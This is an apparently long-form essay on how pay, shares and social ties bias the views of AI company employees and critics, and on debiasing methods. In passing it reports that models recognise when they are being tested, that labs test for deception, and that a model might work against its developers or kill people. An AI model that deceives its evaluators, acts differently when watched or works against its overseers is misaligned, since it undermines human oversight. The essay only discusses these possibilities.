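An employee who answers "no" has admitted something unwelcome, so her answer deserves attention, but it may reflect a difference in information rather than bias. Suppose she thinks, "If I taught at a university, I would doubt that this company does any good." That might be true simply because a lecturer would never have read the internal test results that persuaded her. The question should keep her evidence fixed: "If a university paid me, and I had read the same files and spoken to the same people, would I still think this?"

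Holding the evidence constant is difficult, because her job also influenced what she read. She may have read forty internal memos about the company's safety work and two essays by its critics. If she imagines a lecturer with the same evidence, that lecturer has read the same lopsided selection and might agree with her. The thought experiment can't correct this imbalance, so if she suspects one, she needs to read more of the critics.

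If an employee answers "no", she has less reason to trust her opinion but no evidence that it is false, so she should move towards what people with similar knowledge and no stake think. The "no" may apply to only one of her beliefs. She might find that she would think the company net positive whatever she was paid, but that if she were paid differently she would not think it permissible to work there.

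### Asking about the evidence instead

Some tests don't require people to predict how they would think if their lives were different. In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), the writer Julia Galef collects several thought experiments for noticing motivated reasoning. In one, you ask how credible you would find a piece of evidence if it supported the other side. In another, you ask whether you would choose your present situation if you weren't already in it. An employee would ask whether she would apply for her job today, knowing what she knows now. Galef also suggests imagining that other people no longer held your view, which tests for the influence of colleagues rather than money.

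Galef's question about evidence resembles an instruction that psychologists have tested. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments with 150 participants in total. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. People usually find fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of what they already thought. Telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to prevent this. It helped much more to tell them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had been the opposite.

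If an AI company reports that its model is safe because testers found no sign of deception in 200 trials, an employee can ask whether she would accept 200 trials as enough from a rival. She could also ask a friend to remove the names from both companies' reports before she reads them, although other details might reveal which company wrote which.

*The Reversal Test*, by the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), describes a more formal test for status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. The test applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that an increase and a decrease would both be bad needs to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Most levels of most things are not the best available, so it would be a coincidence if this one were.

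Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. When asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, 60% of those with the reliable service preferred what they had, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Among the customers with the less reliable service, 58% preferred their own and 6% chose the more reliable one. Xiao and colleagues (2021) also found evidence of status quo bias. They repeated four scenarios from the 1988 paper that first demonstrated the bias in experiments, and found strong support for it in three.

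Suppose an employee thinks that delaying each new model by three months for further tests would do more harm than good. The reversal test is to ask whether releasing each model three months sooner, with less testing, would do good. If she thinks it wouldn't, she needs a reason to believe the present schedule is about right. One possible reason, which Bostrom and Ord accept, is that the drawbacks of making the switch can outweigh the benefits of a change. They also consider the argument that evolution has already set a human trait at its best level, and reply that evolution favours reproduction, which is different from happiness. Similarly, an AI company chooses its release dates partly to keep up with rivals, so there is no general reason to expect them to be best for the world.

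The double reversal test addresses the objection that change is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain, and a treatment that raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, so it is hard to argue that making people cleverer would have been bad in the first place.

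To apply this to the release schedule, suppose a fault makes the company's tests less thorough, so it adds three months of testing to compensate. Engineers then fix the fault. If the employee would rather keep the extra three months than go back to the old schedule, she has a strong reason to favour adding them today, when there is no fault.

Unlike with the pay test, other people can check the employee's answers to these tests, because she has to give reasons about the schedule instead of reporting on her own mind. But they test only for attachment to the way things are, and a stake could mislead her in other ways. An employee who wants her company to release everything sooner passes the reversal test however many shares she owns, and so does a critic who wants to close the company.

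### What has reduced bias in trials?

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to reduce bias in 98 business students, who were paired as plaintiff and defendant in the motorcycle lawsuit. Their results counted towards their grades. After reading the case, half of the pairs also read a short note saying that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case. The note then asked the students to list the weaknesses in theirs.

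Among pairs who hadn't received the note, the plaintiff expected the judge to award $21,783 more than the defendant did, on average. Among those who made the list, the gap was $4,676. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%, and average legal costs fell from $27,308 to $13,478.

With only 49 pairs, these figures are imprecise, and the true reduction in the gap could plausibly be as small as $3,000 or large enough to remove the bias entirely. The people who listed weaknesses were also warned about the bias, but the warning probably wasn't what helped. Babcock and Loewenstein review an earlier experiment in which telling people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

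It may matter that the students had to find faults in their own case. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Loewenstein said that having people write an essay for the other side did not work. A student can write such an essay without believing any of it, but she would find it harder to forget a fault in her own case after writing it down, such as "my witness contradicts himself".

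Professionals are harder to correct. In *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, Jeklic (2023) studied 166 legal advisers. Those advising the claimant expected an award 69% higher than those advising the defendant did, and each side found its own arguments 30% more convincing than the other side's. Jeklic tried warning the advisers about the bias, having them consider the other side's perspective, and dialectical bootstrapping, in which a person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, makes another and averages the two. These methods reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

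But experts can benefit from looking for counterarguments. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number already mentioned. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it. An employee whose company has announced that a risk is "below 1%" could list arguments against that figure before making her own estimate.

In each of these successes, someone else set the exercise, whereas people give themselves the pay test. Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, conclude from the research that considering alternatives is the most effective remedy, but that people rarely manage it alone. A biased person may be unwilling or unable to think of plausible alternatives. Asking herself "Am I being fair?" can even make things worse, because the bias can affect her answer too, and having asked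 leaves her more certain that she has dealt with it. An employee who has run the pay test and answered "yes" may therefore become more confident in a belief that she has not really examined.

### Does it help to declare a stake?

The Anthropic employee who defended keeping his shares began by disclosing his job and his stake. Disclosure lets readers allow for a speaker's possible bias, but it can also affect what the speaker says next.

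Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effect of disclosing an adviser's stake in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who could examine the jars closely. Advisers who earned more if the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more if the guess was high suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know.

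Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect their advice to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate, and they may feel freer to exaggerate once the other person has been warned. Either would change what the advisers said, but not necessarily what they believed.

Later experiments have not always found the same harm. The same three researchers found it again in 2011. In 2013, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure did not change how often advisers deceived people or how often people trusted them. In 2019, Sunita Sah found that disclosure could make advice less biased when the setting reminded advisers of a duty to put their clients first. The effect seems to depend on how advisers understand their role, so employees have no good reason to hide their shares. But an employee who has declared her shares still has to deal with the bias, and she should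 not let her honesty about them lead her to argue more strongly.

### A procedure for an employee

An employee can't rely on noticing bias as it affects her, so the useful precautions are ones she sets up beforehand and other people help enforce. Suppose an engineer, before applying to an AI company, writes down how likely she thinks it is that the company is net positive (65%), her main reasons, and the best arguments against them. She gives a dated copy to a friend. Without that record, she could later come to believe she had always held her current view because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that one expected whatever happened. Kenyon and Beaulac report that warning people about hindsight bias does little to prevent it.

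She also writes down what would make her leave. She chooses "if the company releases a model against the written advice of its own safety testers" rather than "if the company stops caring about safety", which would be useless because she could always find some sign that it still cares. She thinks there is a 10% chance of such a release within two years if the company is net positive and a 40% chance if it is not. If it happens, her confidence that the company is net positive should fall from 65% to 32%. She may have heard an excellent explanation for the release by then, but if she is still at 60%, she will have to explain why to her friend.

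Some decisions are hard to specify in advance. An interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, what model capabilities would lead him to halt development if he ran an AI company. Speaking only for himself, he said that no test result could settle it. He would want no part in building a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what stopping would achieve, since it might lead to regulation, or people might laugh and continue the race.

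This is a reasonable view of a company's decision, but it leaves an employee to make a political judgement when the situation arises, which is when her stake is most likely to influence it. In such cases, she could commit in advance to reviewing the evidence instead of resigning. For example, if a model shows signs of working against its developers, she would take a week off and go through the evidence with two people outside the company, sharing only what she is allowed to.

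She also needs to be able to afford to leave. On a salary of $550,000, she might keep about $320,000 after tax. If she spends $100,000 a year, a year's savings would cover more than two years without a job. If she spends $300,000, they would cover less than four weeks. Low spending doesn't reduce what she would forfeit in unvested shares, but it means she could leave without losing her home.

Finally, twice a year she asks someone with the opposite stake to argue against her, such as the head of a nonprofit that wants to hire her or a campaigner for a pause in AI development. She first lists the weaknesses in her company's case, and the other person adds what she left out. That person will be biased too, but she already hears the company's side every day and mainly needs someone with a reason to look for the arguments she is missing.

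Nobody has tested a procedure like this over a career. The students negotiated over an imaginary accident for only half an hour. An employee who lists the same weaknesses repeatedly may stop taking them seriously.

### How do Carlsmith's precautions compare?

Carlsmith did some of this before he joined Anthropic. His written record is unusually good, because he had spent years publishing his views on AI risk. In his essay about joining, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought the company's typical employee was, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation than the company did. He had already accepted the job by then, and he showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, so his earlier work is the better baseline. But that work is mostly about the danger of AI. His opinion of the company itself is recorded less exactly,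 as a "first-pass view" with no probability.

One of his conditions for leaving was fairly concrete: he would treat being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted to as a strong reason to leave. He had agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He and his readers can compare what he publishes before and after joining.

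His other conditions are vaguer. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, but when a reader asked what circumstances would call for this, the essay hadn't specified any. He hoped that if he came to see the job as a mistake, he would admit it and leave. He also expected that if he left, the most likely reason would be that he could do better work elsewhere. Listing two or three events that would make him reconsider would have been more useful than hoping to notice a mistake, which depends on the same introspection as the pay test.

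He planned to arrange his spending and commitments so that he would be comfortable if he left the company or its shares lost value, though he kept the shares and acknowledged that some risk remained. He also planned to stay in touch with people who see things differently, but this is weaker than appointing an opponent because friends who disagree about someone's employer often avoid the subject.

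His most debatable decision was declining to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues'. Such a promise would have been a mistake, because he joined partly to learn how frontier AI development works, and some of what he learned might favour the company. But absorbing colleagues' opinions can feel the same as learning from them.

He could distinguish them, at least roughly, by predicting the change in advance. Suppose the engineer who starts at 65% looks at people like herself who joined AI companies and expects to be at 73% after a year. If she expects good evidence to account for those eight points, she should raise her confidence to 73% now. If she isn't willing to, she must think they will come from her surroundings. If she finds herself at 80% a year later, she should subtract the eight points and treat her confidence as about 72%, unless she can name the facts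 that raised it further and her friend outside the company agrees that they would have raised anyone's.

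## Do critics of AI companies have stakes too?

The campaigner an employee asks to argue against her company also draws a salary. Critics of AI companies have donors, readers, book contracts and friends who agree with them. Some critics think AI could kill everyone and that the companies are making this more likely. Others think this danger is mostly hype and object to other things, such as how the companies use copyrighted work. A stake that favours one of these views may count against the other.

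### Does MIRI pay people to predict disaster?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, takes one of the bleakest views. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states that MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that openly aims to speed up AI, published an essay attacking the book in which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make this case. One reader suggested that money had influenced the essay. Another replied that the same argument applied to Yudkowsky and Soares, because MIRI paid them $600,000 and $235,000 a year, and donations would probably stop if they announced that the risk was very low. The second reader did not believe that money motivated either side, and was objecting to people who accuse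 only one.

Other participants replied that both men could earn as much or more elsewhere. A researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks, started on $310,000 to $460,000, plus probably another $500,000 in equity. Soares, a former engineer at Google and Microsoft, was earning less than a third of that total.

This is a good reply on Soares's behalf. AI companies already employ people who expect a catastrophe, so one might hire him without asking him to change his mind. The reply is weaker for a colleague who writes or campaigns and has no such offer. One participant pointed this out, adding that MIRI's salaries are very high compared with most academic-style research jobs, and that people earn far less for holding strong views about malaria or factory farming. People can make money by believing that AI matters enormously, whether they expect it to save the world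 or destroy it.

Yudkowsky joined the discussion and said he had received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his MIRI salary, partly so that he would have enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. He had also changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he realised that AI might need to be made safe, and told the main funder, who had been paying for a straightforward attempt to build it. In the early 2020s he concluded that the technical work would not be finished in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the world.

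Yudkowsky's change in 2001 is impressive, because it could have cost him his funding. But both changes were towards greater alarm, so they don't show what MIRI's donors would do if he became less worried. Savings can't protect his reputation either. He and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it would be embarrassing to decide later that it could be built safely. However, the reader who quoted the salaries dated his core views to about 2005, long before he earned $600,000 a year, so his pay can't have produced them, though it might help to preserve them.

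### Grants, lawsuits and investments

In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a society that ignores its aviation experts and pays new graduates and bloggers vast sums to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. These "Drone Safety Researchers" all think it likely before they start. The satire makes a fair point about selection. If funders support only people who already believe in a danger, agreement among those researchers is no stronger evidence than agreement among employees whom a company hired because they believe in its mission. But the comparison is funny only to readers who already think an AI catastrophe is as silly as dogs with thumbs, and it gives other readers no reason to think so.

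Critics' social stakes can be as strong as employees'. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) says that almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking, and that their careers, fortunes and romances are tied to it. He expected Jacob Coxon to have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week of leaving Anthropic. If researchers can count on such jobs, they have less to fear from resigning, but they also have a reason to keep agreeing with other critics afterwards.

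Commentators can influence where money goes without earning any of it. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* (2026) that people now trust him to distribute remarkably large sums to causes he believes in. This influence may affect people who hope for the money more than it affects him, since they have a reason not to tell him he is wrong.

Butterick, who wrote *Big AI to humanity* (2026), represents the plaintiffs in eight of the 142 American copyright cases over AI training, and his own work was in the companies' training data. He gains if judges rule against the companies. He has no comparable stake in the belief that AI will exterminate humanity, and he considers such scenarios unhelpful science fiction.

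Some people who attack AI safety advocates have stakes too. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked after Coxon resigned. Much of the campaign came from accounts linked to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that the industry supports. Johnston grants that safety groups are also well funded and that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry. He searched for accounts that were already promoting these attacks, so his figures can't show how common such ties are among sceptics in general.

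### Safety groups that need AI money

A safety group may also have an incentive to criticise AI companies too little. Many potential donors hold shares in Anthropic, whose co-founders alone have made pledges worth $112 billion at the flotation price. A group that expected 0.1% of that would be counting on $112 million, and would get less if the share price fell. Employees' donations, which the company matches, strengthen this incentive.

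The group could sincerely believe in the danger, since its donors do, and still be slow to conclude that Anthropic makes it worse. One writer on an effective altruism forum complained that billionaires allied with the safety movement had invested in Anthropic, and that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours kept recommending jobs there as the company became more commercial. The investors and 80,000 Hours may have thought the company was doing good. A fairer test would compare what a group says when Anthropic breaks a promise with what it says when another company, whose shareholders don't fund the group, does the same.

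If a group that hopes for Anthropic money criticises Anthropic, the criticism deserves extra weight. A listener who assumes that every safety group is paid to be alarmed would wrongly give it less.

### Are the companies' own warnings marketing?

Alexander describes three cynical explanations for why AI companies warn that their own products could be catastrophic, and he thinks all three are clearly false. The first is that the warnings advertise the product, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second is that they distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules to its own advantage. In this explanation, the companies call AI dangerous so that governments will let only a few well-connected companies build it.

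He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. Besides the 2024 survey of AI researchers, he cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Bengio took up activism the same year. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

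Hinton had worked for Google, so he is better described as someone who gave up a stake. His estimates also vary. Bensinger and colleagues quote him suggesting 10% over twenty years on one occasion and more than 50% on another. Even so, Alexander's evidence shows that people can come to fear AI without a company paying them, so a listener could ignore everything the companies say and still take the danger seriously. Alexander's evidence doesn't explain why the companies repeat the warning. They could be doing so both because it is true and because it helps their business, just as a dairy may advertise that milk contains calcium for both reasons.

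Alexander also points out that the leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. Besides Dario Amodei's debate in 2013, he cites a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an employee of OpenAI, said he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers working with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

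Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that when she went in 2009 to stay with people who worried about AI, there were about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was not founded until the following year, and OpenAI not until 2015. One reader accepted that nobody had invented the idea as hype but couldn't rule out that companies were using it as hype now. Another noticed that the leaders of all three big AI companies talk about the risk at least a little, and suspected that doing so can't be very inconvenient for them. The same reader also offered an innocent explanation, that people who expect AI to be momentous are more likely to found AI companies.

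### Does early sincerity excuse what the companies do now?

Amodei's record is good evidence that he believes in the danger, but much weaker evidence of what everyone else at his company believes. In *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) accepts that some executives are true believers, but thinks they share their boardrooms with cynics who find the scare useful for selling software. Karpf thinks the people giving the warnings mean them, but that the warnings create marketing hype anyway.

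Sincere belief can even make the companies' conduct look worse. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that someone who believes superintelligence could soon destroy the world will naturally be horrified that others share this belief and are still building superintelligence at full speed.

His post responds to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that worried companies should stop and worried employees should quit, whatever their rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that care most about safety to be as far ahead as possible, then pause together for as long as their lead lasts and use the time to learn how to make the most advanced models safe. They would release a superintelligence just before a more reckless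 company could. He calls this plan dangerous, but can't think of a better one if the race continues.

Buterin, who has seen Alexander as one of his heroes since his teens, replies that the plan is much the same as openly trying to dominate everyone else. In both cases, people who consider themselves the good guys rush to build something dangerous before the bad guys do.

Alexander's plan explains how a frightened person could keep building in good faith. But she would need to believe that her company will use its lead to work on safety when the time comes, and her stake could easily influence that belief. Nothing Amodei said before Anthropic existed can support it. The leaders' early sincerity is therefore an answer to the charge that they made up the danger, but not to the charge that they are handling it badly.

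Present conduct is better evidence on that point. In September, Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals for slowing down "relatively toothless" in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, which is the kind of sign Legum had not seen.

### Would the plot be foolish business?

Alexander's remaining argument is that these plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". Events in September partly support him, because they suggest that warning about its own technology is a risky way for a company to impress customers. Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Sanders justified it partly by citing what the companies' leaders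 had admitted about their own technology. Senator Josh Hawley then opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

Investors were not put off by the warnings, however. Newton described Anthropic as a $965 billion company in September, and ten weeks later it went public at $1.5 trillion, though the warnings may not have caused the rise. Mowshowitz (2026) noticed in *AI #192* that Anthropic's messages to investors differed from its other rhetoric. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that the company had said in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. He found the sentence very frightening, but an investor could read it as a reason to buy.

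Regulatory capture would be less foolish than the advertising plot, because rules can hurt small companies more than large ones. If complying with a safety law cost $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would have to close. Rules could have this effect even if everyone who asked for them was sincere. So Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), which argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI more consolidated and less transparent, could be right even if there is no plot.

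The details of a company's request for regulation reveal more than the request itself. A company that was truly frightened should support rules that would restrict its own largest models and let independent evaluators publish bad news. *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* (Linford, 2026) relays reports that Anthropic and OpenAI told British lawmakers that voluntary pledges were not enough, but that both sought control over what their evaluators published. The request for binding rules is evidence against the cynics, but the request for control supports them unless it covered only real trade secrets.

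Alexander is right that the companies did not invent the danger. But a warning can be true, sincere and good for business at once, so he goes too far in calling all three stories clearly false.

### Do opposed stakes cancel out?

Even if employees and critics both have something to gain, it is a mistake to ignore all of them or to treat them all alike. In Persuasion's *The "Everyone Is Biased" Bias*, the philosopher Dan Williams calls the second mistake "flattening". Everyone is biased, he writes, but some people are far more biased than others, and some institutions check facts and publish corrections while others don't. He also warns against becoming so preoccupied with bias that one never takes a position.

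Stakes differ in size, in which belief they favour, and in how easily a person could give them up:

| Person | What they could lose | Belief it favours | How easily they could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Anthropic employee | About $16 million in unvested stock units at the flotation price | Working there is permissible | Easy to find work, but only by forfeiting the stock |
| Soares at MIRI | A $235,000 salary and his standing as an author | AI is extremely dangerous | Could earn more at an AI company |
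| Campaigner with no technical skills | A salary and most of her friends | AI is extremely dangerous | Might have to take a pay cut |
| Safety group courting Anthropic shareholders | Future grants | AI is dangerous, but Anthropic is helping | Hard without other donors |
| Investor in AI companies | The value of the investment | AI needs little regulation | Easy if the shares trade publicly |

The employee's $16 million is about 27 years of Yudkowsky's salary. That is a reason to worry more about her stake than his, though not necessarily in proportion to the money.

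Opposite biases cancel out exactly only when they are equally strong. The invented employee says her company is net positive 95% of the time if it is and 75% of the time if it isn't. Suppose a critic says the company is net negative 90% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it isn't. If the employee says "net positive" and the critic says "net negative", a listener who started at 50% that the company is net positive should move to 46%, because the critic is slightly less biased.

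He learns much more when they agree. His confidence that the company is net positive should fall to 12% if both say it does harm and rise to 84% if both say it does good.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. MIRI's researchers also think nobody knows how to do this. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either opinion alone because their employers want such different things. But many people on both sides came from the same small community, so it is weaker evidence than if they had formed their opinions independently.

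Where employees and critics disagree and both deserve a heavy discount, a listener should rely on what he can check for himself. When Samin published his case against Anthropic, one reader recommended treating it roughly as a compilation of links and mostly discarding the narrative, which is a sensible way to use a biased source on either side. Samin asked readers to point out any factual errors so that he could correct them. A listener doesn't have to trust Samin or the company to check whether it made a promise and broke it. He can't check in the same way what rivals would have done if the company had never existed, so discounting both sides should make him less certain of whatever he already thought about that.

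### What good disclosure looks like

Casey Newton's column about Coxon's resignation opens with the disclosure "This is a column about AI. My fiancé works at Anthropic," followed by a link to his full ethics statement. Newton calls AI companies "flawed messengers" about the danger and says people can reasonably accuse them of marketing and regulatory capture. A reader who knows about his fiancé can give that criticism a little more weight and be more careful with his praise.

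Butterick is similarly specific about his eight lawsuits. The reader with OpenAI shares who criticised Samin's post disclosed more. He said he was friends with people Samin had attacked elsewhere, and explained how his shares might gain if his friends' company succeeded. Other people can then see which way his judgement might lean, as well as that he has a stake.

Critics who depend on donations could also disclose their stakes. A safety group that publishes an assessment of Anthropic could state at the top how much of its budget comes from people who own the company's shares, and whether it is asking any of them for more money.

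## What does it show when an employee gives up money or speaks against the company?

An employee can give up a stake instead of just disclosing it. Jacob Coxon did so in early September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

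### What Coxon gave up

Coxon had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months, though Fortune ran the Associated Press story under a headline that gave him three years there. He said that employees have to stay for six months before any shares vest, and added, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

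The sum isn't public. Suppose Anthropic had promised him $4 million of shares over four years. Most of that would have been pay for work he hadn't done yet, which anyone gives up by changing jobs. But an eighth of it, $500,000, would have been his after six months, and he had already worked four of them. Someone who cared mainly about money would have waited the remaining two months, which would also have taken him to early November, about two weeks before the flotation.

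He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if his posts drove researchers or customers there from Anthropic. But the same posts condemned OpenAI, and the slowdown he wants would probably cost both companies money. His criticism of OpenAI goes more clearly against his interest than his criticism of Anthropic does.

### Sincerity and accuracy

Coxon's early exit is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because a sincere person who was mistaken would have made the same sacrifice. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, was sincere but mistaken when he spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would come on 21 May.

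A listener therefore has to ask how Coxon would know each thing he says. He said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he had worked among them at two companies. He also told Mills that models now recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of working with them. He was well placed to know both things, and giving up the shares makes it less likely that he was exaggerating to promote the company.

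His central charge, by contrast, is a prediction from incentives. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." An outsider could make that prediction just as well, so his sacrifice adds little support for it.

Coxon's admission that he had no damning story deserves extra weight, because a man who has just resigned in protest would like to have one. It doesn't prove that Anthropic behaved well, since a pretraining researcher might not see a skipped safety check in four months. But people who cite his resignation as evidence that Anthropic has already cut corners are claiming more than he did.

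Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Their departures are weaker evidence of sincerity because they gave up less, but they had seen much more, so I expect their accounts of how a company behaves to be more reliable.

### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo risked money for the freedom to criticise. He had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022 and resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign what it called a general release. In a general release, each side usually waives its legal claims against the other, but this one also contained a non-disparagement clause,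 a promise not to criticise the company.

Employees who didn't sign within sixty days stood to lose even their vested shares. OpenAI could also bar former employees from the yearly events where they could sell their shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign. His shares were worth about $2 million, 85% of his family's net worth, so he expected to be left with roughly $350,000.

Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the agreements that May, and Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He apologised for the clause and said he hadn't known about it, although Gizmodo reports that he and other senior executives had signed documents that put departing employees' shares at risk. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from the promise not to disparage the company "unless the nondisparagement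 provision was mutual", according to Quartz. By the end of the month, Kokotajlo had confirmed that he still had his vested shares.

His refusal ended up costing him nothing, but it is no less impressive, because he expected to lose the money when he made the decision. Like Coxon's resignation, though, it is evidence only of his sincerity. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario in which AI outperforms people at everything by about the end of 2027. By November he had clarified that his median forecast for AGI was in the 2030s. Knowing that he risked $2 million doesn't help us choose between those dates. His record as a forecaster is more useful, and it includes a 2021 essay about the years to 2026 that got a number of things right.

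He also still had a duty of confidentiality, so he could share his verdict on OpenAI with the public but not all of the evidence behind it. Listeners had to rely on his judgement more than if he could have shown them documents.

### How exit agreements distort the record

Suppose 100 people leave a company, 60 of them with a good opinion of it and 40 with a bad one. If everyone spoke freely, 60% of what the public heard would be favourable. If 36 of the 40 critics sign a promise not to criticise, the public hears 60 favourable accounts and 4 unfavourable ones, so approval appears to be 94% even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

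OpenAI's agreement also forbade people to reveal that it existed, so listeners could not know to allow for the promise, as Piper explains in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. William Saunders left OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. An outsider could not tell whether he had no complaint, preferred privacy or had signed something.

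*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposes adapting a method used by companies that feared secret government demands for their customers' data. Such a company would state on its website that it had never received a demand, and delete the statement if one came. Readers could then infer what had happened without anybody breaking the law. Similarly, former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI can say so. As more of them do, the silence of the others becomes easier to interpret.

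Few people had publicly confirmed their release when that proposal appeared. The exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee, may matter too, because senior people, who know most about how a company makes its decisions, are probably more likely to negotiate such terms. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has been publicly criticised for secret non-disparagement agreements, as Carlsmith mentions.

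### Staff who stay and warn

Some employees warn the public and keep their jobs. As he was joining Anthropic, Carlsmith said AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. After Coxon resigned, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and added that Anthropic was trying its best.

At most companies, an employee who said that the product might kill everyone would soon lose her job. But Anthropic itself told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, talked about the risks just before he rang the Nasdaq's opening bell. An Anthropic employee who repeats the warning is agreeing with him,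 so her statement is hardly testimony against interest. She would risk more by saying the same thing at a company whose leaders dismissed the danger.

The warnings may still be sincere. Newton notes that Hubinger had been saying such things for years. In a 2022 talk, before Claude existed and before there was a product to advertise, he guessed that a model that thought it could kill people would simply do it.

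Other statements are harder for an employee to make. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe is a criticism of the company's readiness as well as a warning about the technology. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further and signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would block work their employers are trying to do. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed, he said he supported the right kind of global ban but wanted to think through the condition about public support, and might still sign.

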